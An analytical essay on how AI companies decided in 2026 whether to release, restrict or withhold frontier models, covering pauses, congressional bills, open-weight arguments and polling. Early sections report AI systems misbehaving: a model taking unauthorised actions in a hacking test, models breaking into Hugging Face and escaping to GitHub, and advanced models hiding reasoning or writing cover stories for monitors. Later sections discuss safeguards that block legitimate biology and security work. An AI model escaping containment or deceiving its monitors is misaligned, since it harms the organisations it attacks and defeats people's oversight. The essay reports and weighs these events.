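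In one incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after it found evidence that it was on the live internet. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test. Anthropic had been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all.

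The same summer, Anthropic revealed that its staff were using a model it calls "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the model appears to be more powerful than Mythos 5, and employees use both heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data. Anthropic says it often trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to sell, so it may have kept Model 2 internal for ordinary commercial reasons.

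In its risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because models already do so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer register improvements. A company that can't measure those improvements may not know how strong its safeguards need to be.

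Meanwhile, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Outsiders could not check either company's pause, and each company had decided for itself when to stop and restart.

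### Doubts inside the companies

By November, the argument had shifted to whether some models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

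According to the article's two dozen sources, the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but it's unclear from the article what share of the staff agrees with them, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the break-in at Hugging Face and the escape to GitHub confirm that containment can fail.

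Some of the employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose early training it had delayed to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Amodei announced the pause on general releases of new advanced models.

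### Is a model safer if it stays inside?

The strongest reason to withhold a model is to prevent misuse. If only 500 vetted people can use it, a criminal has to be one of them or steal access from one. A delay also gives software owners time to fix their software and the developer time to test its safeguards before millions of people start probing them. Some harm from a release is permanent. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but it couldn't take back an attack the model had already written for someone, or answers a rival had collected to train a copy.

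One researcher in the staff debate told Mills that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Such a model could be dangerous even if it passed every safety test, which is another reason a company might sensibly keep it from the public.

Anthropic's spokesperson gave the main reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The summer's evidence supports this. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal OpenAI test, and one of them had never been released. OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products, which were stronger than those in the test, would have prevented the incident.

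A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An agent oversteps its authority in one task out of 100,000. The public gives it 10 million tasks a day, which leads to 100 incidents, and monitors stop 99 of them. The company's own staff give it 100,000 tasks a day, which leads to one incident, and no monitor stops it. Public and staff use each result in one unstopped incident a day, even though the public uses the agent 100 times as much.

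Internal use also has dangers. Researchers may turn off a model's refusals to measure what it can do, and may give it access to valuable systems. If a misaligned model writes code or generates training data for later models, its faults could spread to them. Staff already use Model 2 for such work. Fewer outsiders can also notice if something is wrong.

Withholding a model from the public therefore protects much better against criminal misuse than against misalignment, because a misaligned model can still do harm inside a company that keeps using it heavily. The steps OpenAI took before Astra's release, when it stopped training runs and secured its own systems, are more relevant to misalignment.

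### Proposals in Congress

The June order still leaves reviews voluntary, and several members of Congress want to change that. Within two days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, House members had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

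If the government only has the power to block a model, the developer can release it unless officials object in time. A requirement for approval makes the developer wait until officials agree, even if they are slow or unsure. Requiring approval protects better against a dangerous model that officials don't yet understand, but an understaffed agency could delay a harmless one for months.

Senator Adam Schiff's stricter bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the publication Transformer. The article counted three major proposals in Congress in early December, none of which had become law.

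A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI hadn't released one of the models and was testing both on its own systems. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) also supports placing independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. These monitors could examine even a model like Model 2, which may never be considered for release.

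## Why do advocates think public access is worth the restrictions?

A company whose model is too dangerous to release as it stands can keep it for vetted customers or sell a restricted version to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to sell restricted versions of Fable and Astra. People who defend that choice give six main reasons, several of which would also support releasing a model with no restrictions.

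### A comparison with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would bring benefits of 100 and expected harm of 40. Safeguards that block a few subjects would reduce the benefits to 95 and the expected harm to 4.

| Option | Benefits | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Release with safeguards | 95 | 4 | 91 |
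| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Release with safeguards wins easily. It would lose to no release only if the remaining harm were more than 95.

This result holds across a wide range of possible harm. Suppose the safeguards always reduce the model's benefits by 5 and prevent 90% of the harm. If the unprotected model would do less than about 5.6 of harm, it is best to release it without safeguards, because they would remove more benefit than harm. If it would do more than 950, it is best not to release it, because the 10% of harm that the safeguards fail to prevent would exceed the remaining benefits. Between those values, releasing it with safeguards is best. People who disagree a lot about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on release with safeguards.

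However, the 90% is an average, and safeguards might stop nearly every bored teenager but hardly any well-funded state. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of remaining harm come from ordinary crime, and the fourth comes from a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected harm from catastrophe rises from 1 unit to 100, and releasing the model is a net loss of 8 units.

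Those two chances are hard to distinguish by experience. Even if each release carried a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe, there would be an 82% chance of twenty releases in a row without one. Nobody has measured the rare, severe harms that the ranking depends on.

Scoring no release as 0 is also a simplification, because vetted customers would still benefit from the model and it could still do harm inside the company.

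### Most work is unaffected

Anthropic first argued that blocking a few subjects allowed it to offer Fable 5 for all the others. More than 95% of sessions never triggered a fallback. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that in one day Fable 5 had made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic chose which early customers to quote, so Stripe's experience may be unusually good. But work like this requires no attack code or virology, so the classifiers should rarely interfere with it.

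Counting sessions treats them all as equally valuable, though. Anthropic believes AI can do most to improve the world in biology and medicine, but it blocked almost all biology requests at launch. In one of Anthropic's own projects, Mythos 5 worked largely alone for more than a week on data from millions of cells in 138 animal species. It then designed and trained a smaller model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic says this smaller model beat a recently published model 100 times its size. A university lab that tried the same project with Fable in June would have had most of its requests sent to Opus.

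If the blocked subjects in the invented comparison accounted for 30 of the 100 units of benefit instead of 5, release with safeguards would net 66, only slightly more than the 60 for release without them. If they accounted for more than 36, release with safeguards would net less.

Anthropic can reply that blocked biologists still get an answer from Opus, and that some can now apply for Mythos. Biologists would also have been no better off if Anthropic had withheld Fable from everyone. The small share of blocked sessions is therefore a good argument against withholding a model, but it doesn't show that the restrictions do little harm to the people they block.

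### Better safeguards take time

Anthropic wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It estimated that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed access by weeks or months, and the improved biology classifier did arrive about two months after launch. Waiting for it would also have delayed access for programmers and accountants. If a protected release is worth 91 a year, as in the invented comparison, a two-month delay would lose about 15 of that value.

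The speed of the launch also gave people reason to worry. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a public release of Mythos-level abilities would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later. The safeguards may have been closer to ready than the statement implied, or the company may have settled for less than it had wanted. The long testing before launch makes the first explanation more likely, but few outsiders could have checked at the time.

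The invented comparison also leaves out an advantage of delay, which is that a late benefit usually still arrives, while some harms are permanent. A patient who dies before a new drug is ready is an exception, but that example doesn't support releasing Fable 5 early, because Fable couldn't be used for drug development. Its early release mostly helped with software and office work, which is valuable but rarely urgent.

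Advocates argue more convincingly that a crude filter can be safer than a precise one because, although it blocks more harmless requests, it can also catch more harmful ones. An early release therefore need not add much danger, provided the filter has no serious gaps. Amazon's researchers found a gap within days of the launch, though the evidence suggests it was minor.

### Too many defenders to vet

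In April 2026, a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of verified defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes this as a philosophical split between broad access for verified users and tight restrictions. The companies' approaches have since become more similar, and Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of defenders will need the strongest tools.

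Vetting that many applicants may be possible. If checking each of 200,000 applicants took two hours, the work would occupy about 220 people for a year. These companies are rich enough to pay for that.

People who will never apply are harder to reach. The only IT worker at a small clinic may not think of herself as a cyberdefender. A volunteer who maintains code used by thousands of programs may not know how important it has become. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with organisations like these makes sense, but it leaves out many small ones that criminals also attack.

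Public access doesn't help these people if the model refuses to do their work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models. How much this matters depends on the task. The clinic's IT worker probably needs help understanding a security warning, checking a configuration or writing a patch, which public models can often provide. She is much less likely to need a working attack.

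The number of defenders therefore strongly supports letting public models do everyday security work and making verification quick and cheap, but it does little to justify giving everyone offensive tools.

### Restricted access concentrates power

In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), prefers a future in which power is spread among people in general to one in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He writes that OpenAI wants truly general AI to reach as many people as possible.

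On a podcast that month, Altman had also criticised Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him as saying that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear is probably the most effective way to justify this. He compared Anthropic to a company that tells people it has built a bomb, then offers to sell them a shelter for $100 million, but only if it picks them as customers.

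The joke was unfair in one respect, because Anthropic had promised its partners and other defenders up to $100 million in free usage. Altman also admitted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. On another podcast, he criticised people who are so nervous about AI's risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". He is believed to have meant Amodei, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

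People who don't sell AI models make a similar argument. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, warns that limits on access reduce competition and transparency, and that a government can use safety rules to punish companies it dislikes. It also points out that the June suspension of Fable showed other countries that Washington could cut them off at will, which may lead them to prefer Chinese models.

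But using a model is different from controlling it. Someone with a ChatGPT or Claude account can't inspect the model, can't stop the company from changing what it will answer, and can lose access overnight. Even if a billion people have accounts, the company still makes the important decisions. Altman partly accepts this in his principles, which call for democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI. At OpenAI, though, the chief executive or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

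By September, OpenAI was choosing customers too, limiting Astra's advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that Altman apologised. The restriction was consistent with his principles, under which OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some empowerment for resilience. But Anthropic could have defended its April decision in the same way, so Altman's mockery now looks too harsh.

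Broad access spreads some power. A two-person firm that can rent the same model as a bank can compete more easily with larger firms, and outside researchers can test a developer's claims. This reduces inequality among AI users but does little to narrow the gap between users and developers.

### Companies learn from real use

In 2019, OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it didn't know how the model would affect society. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led the company to "iterative deployment". Under this approach, OpenAI releases models in stages so that society can adjust to each level of ability and the company can learn from how people use them.

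Public use can reveal problems that testing misses. Suppose a fault appears in one session in a million. If 10,000 testers each try the model ten times, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will see it. If the public then starts ten million sessions a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day.

Real users are particularly helpful for finding wrongful blocks, which is partly why Anthropic keeps its 30-day records of Fable traffic. A professional tester trying to get instructions for a bioweapon probably won't think to ask how babies are made, a harmless question that safeguards might block by mistake.

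However, the public can be harmed when companies learn from mistakes after release. A wrongly blocked question does little harm, but a company might learn of a serious gap in its hacking safeguards only after criminals have used it. GPT-2 is also a poor precedent because it was a weak model by current standards. One misplaced worry about it is little evidence about the risks of a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself.

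Altman writes that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company expects periods when it must work with governments to solve serious problems before it continues. A developer can also learn from a few hundred vetted users before it opens a model to millions. Learning from use is a good way to correct common mistakes, but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

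### Others will soon have the same abilities

A developer may achieve little by withholding a model if a rival is about to release an equally capable one. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos within a year. The Stimson Center cites Nathan Lambert's estimate that open-weight models are six to nine months behind the frontier. By that estimate, counting from April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027.

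The security technologist Schneier (2026) goes further in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, calling the Mythos announcement "obviously self-serving" and noting that a British group found that an already public OpenAI model was just as powerful. He also thinks the harness, the surrounding system that puts a model to work, is as important as the model. If he is right, someone with a weaker model and a good harness may be able to do much of what Anthropic was trying to prevent.

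However, a company that releases its model because it expects others to release theirs soon can help cause what it predicts. If every developer reasons this way, the least careful one determines how soon they all release. Release can also speed up copying, which is why Anthropic gave Fable a classifier against distillation.

Many people may be unable to use a model that anyone can download. In a 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, distinguishes models that are available from those that are accessible. For example, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 was free to download but too expensive for many people to run, which kept out both researchers and malicious people. ChatGPT, by contrast, is easy to use without technical skills, and a man was able to plan with it before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck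 outside a Trump building. A polished public product may therefore give an ability to far more people than a free download does.

The Stimson Center recommends strengthening the systems that attackers target instead of relying on restrictions. It wants more money and better procedures for patching software, and it criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

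Because AI abilities spread, a restriction meant to last for years will probably fail. A head start of a few months seems worth having, but mainly if defenders use it for repairs.

### Access without a company's permission

Some critics, including Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, think that public access under company rules falls well short of what society needs. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he fears a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who can do advanced research and which research they can do. He objects to the secrecy of Fable's limits on AI research, and also to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to set them.

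Konwinski compares AI to the early internet, when telecom and computing companies had strong reasons to build closed systems. Engineers chose open protocols instead, so anyone could create a website or start a company without asking permission. He also argues that openness makes technology safer. He writes that "safety is error correction" and that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

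His examples only partly support his argument. Scientists do publish their findings on drugs and aircraft, but a company can't sell a new drug or airliner until a regulator approves it. A field can therefore have open criticism and still require permission. The internet comparison has a similar weakness, since a communication protocol doesn't give every user the abilities of a skilled hacker.

Konwinski proposes a limited form of openness, a research commons in which universities, companies, governments and donors would give independent scientists access to frontier-scale computing and the best models. Someone would still have to decide who could join, but that needn't be a company competing with the applicants. This would answer much of the complaint about hidden limits without giving dangerous abilities to everyone. Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the budgets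 of the largest AI companies, but he hopes a smaller budget would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

Defenders of open-weight models want more. AI Frontiers, in its August 2025 essay, warned of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies "must rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". It gave three practical advantages of having a model's weights:

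- Auditors can examine the model for hidden faults before a hospital or government office relies on it.
- Specialists can adapt it to their own work. At the time, developers had shared more than 38,000 variants of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen.
- Users can run it on their own computers, so they don't have to trust the developer with their data.

In July 2026, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed an open letter making a similar case, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon, but not Anthropic. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because criminals can break into these models and outsiders can't see when the models go wrong. They also said that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging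 Face's experience that month supports their argument. It had to switch to an open-weight model when a closed one wouldn't help it fight off an attack.

Both sides agree on the main danger. The letter's signatories acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. AI Frontiers accepts that removing a model's refusals is sometimes trivial.

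AI Frontiers proposes managing this danger with checks before release. If necessary, governments could require developers to commission outside evaluations of a model, share the findings with official testing institutes and document their reasons for releasing it. This is a reasonable compromise for models whose dangers are modest or well understood. For a model with Astra's hacking ability, though, an honest evaluator would probably recommend against releasing the weights until defenders had caught up.

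Open weights are still the best answer to worries about privacy, surveillance and dependence on one supplier, because safeguards controlled by a company can't fully remove those worries. In the invented comparison, an open-weight release is close to the row without safeguards. Such a release makes most sense for models that add little harm, and more models may fit that description as defences improve.

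### Who profits from wide release

Companies that argue for wide release also make money from it. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. It included the model in subscriptions at launch, but planned to charge extra after two weeks until it had enough computing capacity. In Solaiman's terms, Fable was available to everyone but accessible only to those who could pay.

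Both companies have also been preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported in September that the companies had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. That week, Anthropic was advertising fewer interruptions after customers complained about refusals, cost and data sharing. Either better classifiers or a wish to please customers could explain that change.

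Withholding a model can also serve a company's commercial interests. Altman and Schneier both suspect that Anthropic benefited from calling Mythos too dangerous to sell. Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, and OpenAI and Google keep their own best models closed. However, nonprofits such as Mozilla and EleutherAI also signed the letter.

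A profit motive doesn't make an argument wrong. If Stripe's programmers saved two months of work, the saving is real even though Anthropic was paid. But companies have an incentive to overestimate the benefits of their models and underestimate the remaining harm, so outsiders should check those estimates most carefully.

### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked Americans more about AI regulation than about who should be able to use a powerful model, but their results give some idea of which option people would prefer.

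The day after Fable 5's launch, the AI Policy Institute began a survey of 1,007 likely voters that made them choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results:

| Choice | Preferred the first | Preferred the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
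| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Voters liked the middle option best, as advocates of restricted release do. But they preferred a ban to no regulation, while the invented comparison ranks release without safeguards above no release. The questions weren't quite the same, because the ban covered systems more powerful than today's and would last only until research proved them safe. The standards option may also have gained support because it mentioned preventing bioweapons.

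Other polls suggest that people would accept slower progress in return for safety. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. It also found that 52% worried more about people misusing AI than about autonomous AI agents, while 33% worried more about the agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half say the same about promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

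In an older survey, voters cared much more about keeping dangerous models away from bad actors than about making sure that everyone benefits, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. Advocates of wide release can't assume that the public shares their priorities.

People don't seem to want the companies to decide alone, either. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey from June, while Fable 5 was suspended. In it, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, and 16% preferred the company. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% didn't know enough about the dispute to say. Of all respondents, 43% thought the industry's own proposals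 for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

Some people want tighter restrictions than the companies apply. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that 76% of respondents opposed letting publicly available AI tools give instructions for making weapons. It also found that 54% opposed letting them give medical information that stops short of a definite diagnosis, while only 27% would allow it. Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology filter in August partly to allow more of this kind of help.

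The same survey found that 30% of people had asked AI for health advice and another 22% would consider it. Some people may therefore want AI tools to withhold information that they themselves would ask for.
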